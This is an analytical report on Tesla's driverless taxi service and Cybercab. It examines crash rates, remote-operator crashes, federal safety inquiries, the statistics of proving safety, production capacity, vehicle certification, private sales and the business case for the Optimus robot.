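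Remote drivers had crashed five of Tesla's taxis by the end of August 2026, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). One taxi drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, another hit a dumpster at about 1 mph, and a third touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph. In the two earliest crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, each car carried a safety monitor but no passengers, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026).

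A remote takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report, so it is almost inevitable that every takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert stresses. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of takeovers, so readers can't tell whether five crashes came from 50 takeovers, which would be alarming, or from 5,000, which would not.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found no remote driver at the controls in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. Tesla had five such crashes, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control. Tesla's service therefore still depends on human driving in some difficult situations.

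### Cameras without lidar

Cameras record light, and the software has to work out distances from the images, which fog, dust and low sun can spoil. Lidar supplies its own light, and radar works well in fog. Critics want a car to have at least one of these so that it can still sense its surroundings if the cameras fail.

Tesla once used radar as well as cameras but began removing it in mid-2021, according to Just Auto. Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must decide which one to rely on when their readings conflict. Tesla also points out that people drive using their eyes. Both arguments have some merit, but people also crash in fog, and Waymo has shown over hundreds of millions of miles that software can combine different sensors.

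The critics' best evidence comes from an NHTSA inquiry into FSD (Supervised). The agency began it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA suspects that the software doesn't always detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. By March 2026, when the agency moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage, it had linked nine crashes to the problem and was examining six more, Electrek reported. In several of the crashes FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to the agency, as quoted by Just Auto.

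These were customers' cars from the 2024 model year or earlier, so the crashes may not reflect what the newest taxis can do. A taxi company can also suspend its service in fog. But a driverless car has no driver to warn, so it has to recognise by itself that it can't see and then stop somewhere safe.

### How Electrek reached one crash per 57,000 miles

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, which publishes the data. Tesla had reported 14 such crashes in Austin after about eight months of service, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A monitor was in the car for almost all of the service's miles in that period.

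Electrek divided those 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles to get one crash every 57,000 miles. It estimated the mileage by extending a Tesla chart, which showed roughly 700,000 paid miles by November 2025, to mid-January. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that Tesla never confirmed the 800,000-mile figure.

The estimate depends on how one reads the chart. In January, Electrek put the November total at 500,000 miles, which with nine crashes gave one crash per 55,000 miles. Using 700,000 would have given one per 78,000.

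Tesla's paid miles also don't match the crash count in two ways. They leave out driving between passengers, when a car can also crash. If 60% of the miles were paid, as in the earlier illustration of a robotaxi's profit, the cars drove about 1.3 million miles in total and crashed once every 95,000. But the paid miles also include the Bay Area, where the crashes in this count did not happen, and removing those miles would raise Austin's crash rate. Without a mileage figure for Austin alone, nobody outside Tesla can tell which error is larger.

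### Which human crashes to count

American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, according to NHTSA data cited by TechSpot. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, and including an estimate of those raises the rate to about one every 200,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report gives a benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

The table applies all three to the 14 early crashes and to the 24 crashes that Motorhead counted in driverless cars over about 2 million miles through September 2026.

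| Human benchmark | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes compared | Expected in 2 million driverless miles | Tesla's 24 crashes compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, one per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 times | 4 | 6 times |
| Minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4 times | 8.7 | 2.7 times |
| Including unreported, one per 200,000 miles | 4 | 3.5 times | 10 | 2.4 times |

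The lowest benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, is the wrong comparison for Tesla's total, because that total includes contacts that few drivers would report to the police. For example, Tesla reported to NHTSA that one of its cars had touched a parked car at 0.4 mph. Even one per 200,000 miles is somewhat harsh on Tesla, because it covers all American roads, including motorways, where drivers crash less often per mile than on city streets.

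Waymo's record shows how misleading this method can be. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* divides Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by its 1,267 reported crashes and gets one crash every 98,600 miles. On that measure, Waymo is also at least twice as dangerous as a human driver, yet more careful studies have found that it injures far fewer people than human drivers do. The measure ignores how hard the cars hit and what they hit. Allowing for chance, the true rate for Tesla's driverless cars could be anywhere from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000, so the two companies' raw crash rates may not differ.

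Another weakness in the early figures favours Tesla, because monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. Tesla hasn't published how often monitors stepped in.

### Crashes in driverless cars

Musk said in April that the driverless service had caused no injuries and "certainly no fatalities". Elluswamy said Tesla had "zero incidents", citing its filings with NHTSA. They were right about the driverless cars, whose first crash in Motorhead's count came in May, but not about the whole Robotaxi service, which had reported at least 14 crashes by then.

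The crash-free record also covered few miles. Tesla's driverless cars had driven a total of 380,000 miles by July, and that total had been growing by more than 10% a week, so it was probably no more than about 110,000 miles in late April. A fleet that crashed once every 57,000 miles on average would have about a one-in-seven chance of driving 110,000 miles without a crash.

The record since then is no longer clean:

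| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Approximate driverless miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August | 9 | 620,000 | 69,000 |
| September | 6 | 1,000,000 | 167,000 |

Tesla's mileage grew much faster than its crashes, which suggests that the taxis were becoming safer. Motorhead concluded the opposite from a jump in crashes in August and September, but there were 18 crashes in roughly the first million miles and six in the second. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the monthly mileages are rough and late reports could add to September's total.

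Musk's statement about injuries is no longer true either. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders on board, and one later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Motorhead's count of 24 driverless crashes includes one injury crash in that category and no deaths. Two of the 19 crashes with a monitor on board injured someone.

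Cybercabs had been in eight reported crashes by mid-November, four driverless and four with a human supervisor, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. In one driverless case, another vehicle rear-ended the Cybercab. Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a minor injury that involved a hospital after a 5 mph crash in Austin, but according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver, and none of the driverless crashes happened at more than about 5 mph.

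These figures mostly predate the 24-hour service that began in November. Cybercabs in Austin used to stop at 11 p.m., so there is little evidence yet on how they drive overnight, when cameras have the least light.

### The record of customers' cars

Tesla has far more data on FSD (Supervised), which its customers have used for billions of miles. It advertises that drivers using the software have many fewer serious collisions than other drivers. That comparison doesn't measure how safe the software is alone, because a person was supervising it for all those miles and could correct its mistakes. People may also use FSD more on easy roads.

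In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He relied on a Reuters investigation and also criticised gaps in the agency's data.

Serious crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance have become more common. Motorhead found that in the first nine months of 2026, such crashes in which an airbag inflated rose 186% on city streets, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. The number of FSD users grew by only 67% in the year to September. But Taneja said in April that customers were also driving farther with the software, and Motorhead notes that the share of city driving has grown. The risk per mile may therefore have risen much less than the number of crashes.

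### What 10 million miles can show

A fleet that has killed nobody may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough. If deaths occur at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

**Highest plausible death rate after *N* miles without a death ≈ 3 ÷ *N***

"Plausible" here means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. NHTSA put the American rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023 and estimated about 1.20 for 2024. Tesla would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe as the 2023 average, or 250 million using the 2024 estimate.

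Even if all of Tesla's 10 million "autonomous miles" were driverless and nobody died, under the rule the true death rate could be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, about 24 times the average for human drivers. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 28% chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone.

Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so the same number of miles gives a more precise estimate of their rates. Police-reported crashes injure roughly 75 people for every 100 million miles driven in the United States.

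| Outcome | Expected in 10 million miles at human rates | What 10 million miles could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.13 | Only an extremely dangerous fleet |
| People injured | 7.5 | A large difference from human drivers |
| Crashes, including unreported ones | 50 | A difference of about 30% or more |

Two or fewer injuries in 10 million miles would be good evidence that Tesla's cars were safer than average, and 14 or more would be good evidence that they were more dangerous. Any number in between could easily be due to chance. For minor crashes, 10 million miles is enough to limit the role of luck, and the main difficulty is finding a crash rate for human drivers that covers the same kinds of crash.

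Tesla's cars may have been driving 1.5 million miles a week by December. At that rate, they would take about three more years to reach 240 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles, even if another driver was entirely to blame. Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles by June, has already had such a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

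Software changes make the cars' safety harder to judge. V15 replaces much of the system that drove the first few million miles, so a good record for the old version is only partial evidence about the new one. Tesla can't wait until its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles before every update, so the company and its regulators will have to rely on data about injuries, less serious crashes and near misses.

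### Federal inquiries into how the cars drive

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file to consider a petition asking it to investigate whether Tesla's taxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency has not yet agreed to investigate, though Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) called this a probe. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents in all, with no crashes or injuries, and estimates that the petition covers 1,000 cars.

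NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Four incidents are too few to show how often the cars speed near schools, but Tesla can easily test the allegation by comparing its cars' logs with the times when each zone is active. If the allegation is true, the maps Tesla is making to correct speed-limit errors might solve the problem.

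In October 2025 NHTSA began a broader investigation, covering almost 2.9 million customers' cars, into whether FSD breaks traffic laws. It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of those reports, a Tesla using FSD drove through a red light and then collided with other vehicles in the junction.

The number of reports is small for a fleet of that size. An attentive driver could have braked, but a driverless taxi runs a version of the same software without a driver. The red-light cases are more worrying for Robotaxi than a much larger number of scrapes with dumpsters, because they happen at speed and endanger other people. NHTSA is separately examining how Tesla reports its crashes, Electrek noted in March. The agency is also auditing how Tesla certified the Cybercab.

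### What Waymo publishes, and what Tesla could

Waymo has set the standard for disclosure. In 2025 its researchers published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, comparing its rate of each type of crash with that of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in such results, but it publishes the underlying data so outsiders can check them. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on claims over 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

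Tesla has published nothing comparable for its taxis. Until May 2026 it withheld the written descriptions of its crashes from the public version of NHTSA's data. Those descriptions matter because a crash coded "fixed object" could involve either a pothole or a wall. They also revealed the first two crashes that happened while a taxi was being driven remotely, which Tesla had not marked as such elsewhere in its reports.

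A fair assessment would require Tesla's total driverless miles, including those without passengers, for each city, month and software version. Researchers could match those miles to crashes, counting only crashes that injured someone, inflated an airbag or involved a police report, because records of human driving also cover these. They would then compare Tesla's crash rate with that of people driving on similar streets at similar hours. They would also need the number of remote takeovers, and of interventions by monitors when Tesla tests a new version, to determine how much of the safety record is due to the software.

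With that information, injuries could give a fairly clear answer long before deaths do. Over 50 million miles, drivers at the national average would injure about 37 people. If Tesla's cars injured half as many, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Tesla could reach 50 million miles around the middle of 2027 if it kept driving as many miles each week as it probably did in early December.

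## Whether Cybercabs can become most of Tesla's output

A good safety record would let Tesla run a larger Robotaxi fleet. In its April report, Tesla forecast only that the Cybercab would become the largest-volume vehicle in that fleet, but Musk told investors that it would probably make up most of Tesla's total production.

Cybercabs already make up most of Tesla's fleet in Texas, where the company had 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys registered by 4 December. They are still far from being most of its output. Tesla built about 1.32 million cars in the first nine months of 2026, more than 1,000 for every Cybercab it had registered in Texas by December.

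A Goldman Sachs analyst asked Musk whether Tesla might still develop a family car or a compact one. Musk replied that the Cybercab was the compact car and that "90% of miles driven are with one or two people", according to Alvarez's transcript.

### Miles driven and cars bought

Musk's 90% is roughly right for American household cars. The federal National Household Travel Survey found an average of 1.67 people in the car for each mile driven in 2017, and about 1.5 in 2022, though the 2022 survey was much smaller and taken soon after the pandemic. An average of 1.5 fits Musk's figure if drivers are alone for 65% of miles, have one passenger for 25%, and travel in groups averaging 3.5 people for the rest. The 2017 average fits less well. If drivers were alone for 60% of miles that year and the larger groups were the same size, cars carried one or two people for only about 82% of miles.

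A driverless taxi needs even fewer seats than these figures suggest, because one person in every private car is there to drive it. A parent driving two teenagers to a football match uses three seats, but the teenagers could go by themselves in a Cybercab.

However, people choose cars that can also handle their less common trips. A family that drives alone or in pairs for 90% of its miles still buys a car with five seats because it wants a back seat for the other 10%. Few Americans have bought small two-seaters when they were available. Smart sold about 25,000 Fortwos in the United States in 2008, the model's best year there, and stopped selling it there in 2019.

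A taxi company can send a two-seater to a couple and a Model Y to a family, so it can match its cars to the trips people take. Musk's argument therefore depends on most Teslas becoming taxis, or on households keeping a Cybercab as a second car.

Even if most travel were by taxi, the Cybercab's share of production would be smaller than its share of miles, because a car that lasts longer needs replacing less often. Tesla says it designed the Cybercab to last 500,000 miles. If Tesla's other cars last 200,000 miles and Cybercabs drove half of all Tesla miles, Cybercabs would make up 29% of the cars Tesla had to build each year. They would have to drive about 71% of the miles to reach half of production. At Musk's figure of 90% of miles, they would make up 78% of production.

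Musk also said in April that all Tesla models except the Roadster would eventually be autonomous vehicles of different sizes. A driverless Tesla with four or five seats could carry couples as well as families, so it would take some of the Cybercab's share.

### How Tesla builds the car

The Cybercab is small and light for an electric car, at 3,113 pounds. It has front-wheel drive, a 48 kWh battery and a range of about 293 miles. It has no rear window or side mirrors, and its doors open upwards automatically. The car seats two on a bench and has a 21-inch touchscreen and 20.1 cubic feet of luggage space, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. It can carry 617 pounds, which leaves about 200 pounds for luggage with two large adults on board.

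Tesla's case for building millions of Cybercabs depends on a new manufacturing method it calls the "unboxed process". In an ordinary car factory, workers weld the body into a box, paint it, and send it down a line where workers reach inside to fit the seats, wiring and dashboard. Only a few people can work on each car at once, and a delay at one station holds up the stations behind it.

In the unboxed process, Tesla builds large sections of the car separately and at the same time, while they are still open and easy to reach, then joins them near the end. The company says this makes the production line half as long. The Cybercab also has about half as many parts as a Model 3, and its plastic body panels get their gold colour in the mould, so Tesla doesn't have to paint them.

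At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk set a long-term goal of building one Cybercab every 10 seconds and suggested that one every five seconds might be possible, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A factory that kept up the 10-second pace day and night would build about 3.2 million cars a year, more than Tesla's listed capacity for the Model 3 and Model Y combined. Tesla has never used the Cybercab's production method for a mass-market car, so there is no record yet of how fast the line can run or how often it stops.

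### From the first car to 125,000 a year

Tesla built the first Cybercab without a steering wheel in February 2026 and began continuous production in April, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026). Musk had predicted a slow start, which is normal for a new car because a shortage of any one new part can stop the whole line.

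In July Tesla dropped volume production of the Cybercab from its plan for the year. Paid rides still began in Austin on 3 September, but the launch needed only a few dozen cars. In October Tesla listed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* put the number built so far at a few hundred.

Registrations give a rough idea of the pace since then. Tesla added 775 Cybercabs to its Texas register between 21 October and 4 December, about 18 a day. At that rate, it would add roughly 6,400 a year, or 5% of the listed capacity. Tesla has probably built more than it has registered, so the factory may be running somewhat faster, but almost certainly far below the 340 a day needed to reach that capacity.

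Listed capacity has been a poor guide before. Tesla also listed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year, about eight times as many as Americans have been buying. The Model 3 is a more encouraging precedent. Tesla built fewer than 3,000 in the second half of 2017, when production began, and about 153,000 in 2018. A slow first eight months for the Cybercab therefore doesn't rule out a rapid rise in 2027. But Tesla had hundreds of thousands of reservations for the Model 3, whereas it will have to put most of the Cybercabs to use itself.

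Some of the people who prepared the Cybercab for production won't be there to expand it. Electrek reported that the vehicle's programme manager left days after the first car came off the line, and that the head of assembly followed in March.

How many Cybercabs would count as "most" depends on what happens to Tesla's other cars:

| What happens to Tesla's output | Cybercabs needed for half of it |
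|---|---|
| Total stays at the 2025 level, so Cybercabs replace other models | 820,000 a year |
| Other models stay at the 2025 level, and Cybercabs come on top | 1.64 million a year |
| Total reaches Musk's goal of 5 million around 2030 | 2.5 million a year |

If Tesla built 125,000 Cybercabs in 2027 and doubled the number every year, it would build 1 million in 2030. That is more than half of Tesla's 2025 output but only a fifth of the output Musk wants by then. His two forecasts are hard to meet together unless "long-term" means well into the 2030s.

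### The battery limit

In April Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, said the biggest limit on the company's car output was battery packs, not cells. Cells are the small units that store energy, and a pack combines hundreds or thousands of them with cooling, wiring and electronics inside a case. Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, said Tesla was refitting its almost ten-year-old pack lines in Nevada and adding capacity in Berlin and China.

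Whether cells or packs are scarce matters for the Cybercab because its battery is small. Building 820,000 Cybercabs a year would take about 39 gigawatt-hours of cells, enough for only around 520,000 Model Ys with 75 kWh each. Tesla can therefore get more cars from a limited supply of cells by building Cybercabs, but this helps much less if packs are scarce, because every car needs one pack, whatever the pack's size.

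The Cybercab uses the same 4680 cells as the Cybertruck, large cylindrical cells that Tesla makes itself. A Cybertruck's battery holds about 123 kWh, 2.6 times as much as a Cybercab's. Building around 15,000 fewer Cybertrucks a year would free enough cells for roughly 40,000 Cybercabs. That would help in 2027, but 820,000 Cybercabs would need about 20 times as many cells.

### What 820,000 Cybercabs a year would do

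Tesla can't build taxis at this rate for long without changing how a large number of people travel. The table is based on each car driving 60,000 miles a year, as in the earlier example of a robotaxi's profit.

| Fleet | Cars | Miles a year | Compared with US ride-hailing | Share of all US driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's production | 820,000 | 49 billion | 2 times | 1.5% |
| Five years' production | 4.1 million | 246 billion | 10 times | 7.5% |
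| Every car lasts 500,000 miles | 6.8 million | 410 billion | 17 times | 12% |

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Ride-hailing cars drive about 23 billion miles a year, though this is a much rougher estimate. Lyft gave about 828 million rides in 2024 and has roughly a quarter to a third of the American market, which suggests around 3 billion ride-hailing rides a year. Waymo's cars drive 7.8 miles per ride, including empty driving, and the estimate applies that ratio to all ride-hailing.

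The first year's Cybercabs could therefore provide every Uber and Lyft ride in the country using only half their available time. By the fifth year, the fleet would need to provide more than 31 billion rides a year, about 93 per US resident. That is far more than the present market, so most of the demand would have to come from people who now drive themselves.

Whether car owners switch to robotaxis will depend largely on price. The motoring club AAA puts the full cost of owning a new car at roughly 80 cents a mile. A taxi at $1.20 a mile would suit someone who drives little or pays a lot for parking, but a commuter who drives 15,000 miles a year would lose money by giving up the car. To fill millions of taxis, Tesla would probably have to charge well under 80 cents a mile, which would be profitable only if its costs fell close to its target of 30 cents.

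Selling Cybercabs abroad, where Tesla already has most of its customers, would let them serve a larger population. But European and Chinese regulators must approve cars before they go on sale, and Musk said in April that he did not know when driverless service might start in Europe.

Tesla could also sell Cybercabs to private owners, who would use them much less than a robotaxi service would. If every Cybercab went to a private owner who travelled 12,000 miles a year, one year's production would cover only 10 billion miles a year. Private sales would make it much easier for the Cybercab to become most of Tesla's output, but Tesla plans to keep the vast majority of them.

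### Whether the car is legal

This assumes Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes. US law bars a company from selling a car that doesn't meet an applicable safety standard, according to govinfo's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as every carmaker does with a new model.

A company whose car doesn't comply can apply for an exemption lasting two or three years (NHTSA, *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*). For new safety technology, the statute limits an exemption to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months (govinfo), which is 2% of the Cybercab line's listed capacity. Congress has considered raising the limit to 90,000, which would still be less than the capacity Tesla says it has and far less than 820,000 cars.

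Tesla says it doesn't need an exemption because the Cybercab meets every applicable standard. When someone asked on X whether the 2,500 limit applied, Moravy answered "No." But many of the standards are written for vehicles with a driver. For example, the braking standard requires that a foot control activate the brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedal.

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification on 3 September, the day paid rides began. It estimated that the audit covered 1,000 cars and said it would consider how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as "inapplicable" (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A week later the agency sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests for information. Tesla had to answer under oath and faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal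 to sell*, 2026).

The requests suggest two ways Tesla may have certified the car. One is by deciding that a rule about a driver's controls doesn't apply to a car without a driver. This is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose, since a pedal is no use with nobody to press it. But it is harder to reconcile with the braking standard's wording, and NHTSA proposed in June to change that standard for cars that people will never drive. The change would be much less necessary if the standard already exempted those cars, though regulators sometimes rewrite a rule just to make it clearer.

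Alternatively, Tesla may have fitted temporary controls, tested the car with them, and then removed them. NHTSA asked about this. According to Rivers in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026), removing the controls could create a different problem, because a carmaker must not disable equipment that the standards require. The agency also asked about mirrors and about turn signals, which normally cancel when the driver straightens the steering wheel.

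Tesla's answers were due on 30 September. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's response is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information. Carmakers often keep test data and designs from competitors, but withholding even the list of standards that Tesla considers inapplicable is harder to justify, and it prevents outsiders from judging the legal argument. NHTSA had not announced a finding by early December.

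In 2022 Zoox did what Tesla is doing now and certified its own taxi without a steering wheel, and NHTSA opened an investigation. After about two years Zoox gave up and said it would seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox's taxis are now subject to the 2,500-vehicle limit. At about 18 new registrations a day, Tesla would pass 2,500 Cybercabs in mid-February 2027.

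Tesla has better prospects than Zoox had, because the government is rewriting the rules. NHTSA is working on eight changes, including to the standards for brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hopes to finish in the coming months. It stressed that "existing standards remain in force" until then. Moravy told investors that Tesla had a "great relationship" with the agency's head and had discussed the Cybercab with the agency for years. If NHTSA finishes the new rules before it reaches a decision, future Cybercabs may comply without dispute, although the cars already on the road might not.

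The U.S. Department of Transportation has proposed letting an exemption cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which could help with those older cars. Tesla could also fall back on a Cybercab with ordinary controls. In April it was building a version with a steering wheel alongside the driverless one (Quartz, 2026). Such a car would avoid most of the legal problems, but it would be much closer to the cheap small car Tesla cancelled in 2024 than to the taxi Musk described.

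### Buying a Cybercab

On 13 November Tesla announced that "select customers" could buy a Cybercab for personal use, as Levin reported in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. At $29,990 before tax, it is Tesla's cheapest car. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and, after the first month, must pay $299 a month for the software. Over five years the subscription adds about $17,600, bringing the total to about $47,600 before electricity, insurance and repairs.

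These terms could make private sales attractive to Tesla. It gets the price of the car at once and then collects three times as much each month as it does from an FSD subscriber. It also has leverage over owners, because it can suspend the driving software if they break the subscription agreement, and a Cybercab can't drive without that software.

The Cybercab works only in the parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla runs its taxis, and Tesla can change the boundaries. An owner in Austin can't take it to a small town outside the service area, or even to Dallas. The car also can't use a home charger, because it accepts only the direct current that fast-charging stations supply. For now it would suit someone who lives and works inside a service area and owns or rents another car for longer trips.

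An owner also has to rely on Tesla's remote staff when the car gets stuck. At the December meeting Musk said the software to let owners move it themselves was unfinished. Austin's firefighters, however, have learned to move the car using its touchscreen when it blocks a street. Until owners can do something similar, every private Cybercab will add to the remote staff's work, as a taxi does, but won't bring in fares.

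Musk said Tesla would sell a small number of Cybercabs in December (刘, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, 2026), with wider sales in 2027. He warned a shareholder who hoped to own one that "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars. Since Tesla chose the buyers and the numbers are tiny, the December sales will give almost no information about how many people want a two-seater they can't drive.

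### Evidence that would settle the question

Separate monthly production figures for the Cybercab would show whether the factory can produce what Tesla expects. If Tesla built 10,000 a month by the end of 2027, the line would be running close to its listed capacity, and Tesla would have shown that the unboxed process works at a useful scale. If it were still building fewer than 1,000 a month by then, Cybercabs could not become most of Tesla's output by 2030. The number of Cybercabs sitting unused in car parks would also matter, because Tesla can keep the line running by building taxis it has no use for.

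NHTSA could settle the legal question by accepting Tesla's certification or by changing the standards. If it found against Tesla under the current rules, that would limit Cybercabs to a few thousand a year until the rules changed, even if the factory could build more.

Demand will take longest to measure, but Tesla could start in Austin. It knows how many passengers each ride request is for, so it can calculate how often a Cybercab would have been big enough. It can also track the share of miles driven with a paying rider as it adds cars. If that share stays about the same when Austin has five or ten times as many Cybercabs, without deep fare cuts, there may be enough demand for hundreds of thousands across the country. If the share falls below about half, the extra cars would probably lose money, and Tesla would have to sell far more Cybercabs to private owners than Musk now plans.

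## What the Optimus robot adds to the business case

Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue and the Cybercab about 15%, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. At the time, Tesla had not earned any revenue from the robot, opened orders for it or announced a price.

Musk's percentages leave 5% for everything else Tesla does. If the existing business kept its 2025 revenue of $94.8 billion, Optimus would have to bring in about $1.5 trillion a year. At $30,000 each, that is about 50 million robots a year, more than half the number of new cars sold worldwide. Tesla would need fewer robots if it rented them out by the hour, but the business Musk describes would still be many times larger than the present company.

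### Why Musk expects robots to outsell cars

In April Musk called Optimus "probably the biggest product ever", from Tesla or any other company. He wants a robot that can do a job after someone asks for it or shows it a video, without any programming. A car only provides transport, and few households need more than two. With a general-purpose robot, Tesla could compete for a share of what employers spend on labor. American employers pay roughly $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, about 20 times what Americans spend on new cars. Winning 1% of that $15 trillion would bring in more than Tesla's 2025 revenue.

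The potential market is therefore easy to believe in, but only if the robot can do many kinds of work. Factories already have robot arms that weld, paint and lift, often faster than people can. A humanoid can work in places built for people and use their tools, an advantage that matters most when the work changes often. A humanoid that can do only two or three fixed jobs would have to compete with cheaper non-humanoid machines.

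### What the robot shares with the cars

Elluswamy told investors in July that the team behind FSD also works on Optimus and uses the same approach, "pixels in, controls out", according to Tesla's call transcript. In both the cars and the robot, a neural network turns camera images into commands. A car's network only has to steer, accelerate and brake, but each of the robot hands that Tesla showed in 2024 can move in 22 independent ways.

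Tesla also uses the same training computers in Texas and the same chip designs for its cars and robots, so it can spread those costs over both. The next chip, AI5, is due in Optimus around April 2027 and has about ten times the computing power of AI4, according to 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

A shared design doesn't increase the supply of chips, however, and Musk says today's suppliers can't make enough for Optimus to reach large volumes. His solution is Terafab, a chip factory planned with SpaceX, but Tesla doesn't expect volume production there until late 2028, a year after Musk expects to be making useful robots at scale.

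Tesla's billions of miles of driving data are of little use to the robot, since a network can't learn from them how to pick up a bolt. Musk acknowledged in October that Optimus, unlike FSD, has no fleet of customers' machines to learn from. Tesla instead records its factory workers doing their jobs, has a smaller team perform high-quality demonstrations, and uses videos from the internet. The robots then practise in simulation and in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, where they attempt tasks and learn from the results.

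Tesla therefore has to build many robots before it has a useful one to sell. The first units are closer to test equipment than to products, and some may soon be out of date because parts of the design are still changing.

### Hands, parts and varied tasks

Musk and his critics largely agree on the robot's main technical problems. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Lambert (2026) described a report that the hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up, and the software couldn't apply what it had learned to new tasks. A month later, Musk cited the hands, durability and AI when he said customer deliveries would begin in late 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

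Hands are difficult because they need to be strong, precise and durable, with many small moving parts in a tight space. The rest of the body has to be reliable too. A car that breaks down can usually roll, but Musk pointed out in July that a 70-kilogram robot that "just flopped over" has to be carried away.

Most of Optimus's roughly 10,000 different parts are also new. Musk said in April that production would move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part", according to Alvarez's transcript. Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens for its cars from established suppliers, but Musk says "there is no supply chain" for Optimus. He may be overstating this, since Zhou (2026) reported in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that Tesla was auditing potential suppliers in China. But when a shareholder asked in December where Tesla would get many millions of precision gears, Musk said the company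 was inventing new ways to make them and named no supplier.

Varied work may be the hardest problem. A robot that handles a part every 30 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time would still fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to fix any failure it couldn't correct itself. A 99.9% success rate would mean about one failure per shift, but a new task could bring the failure rate back up.

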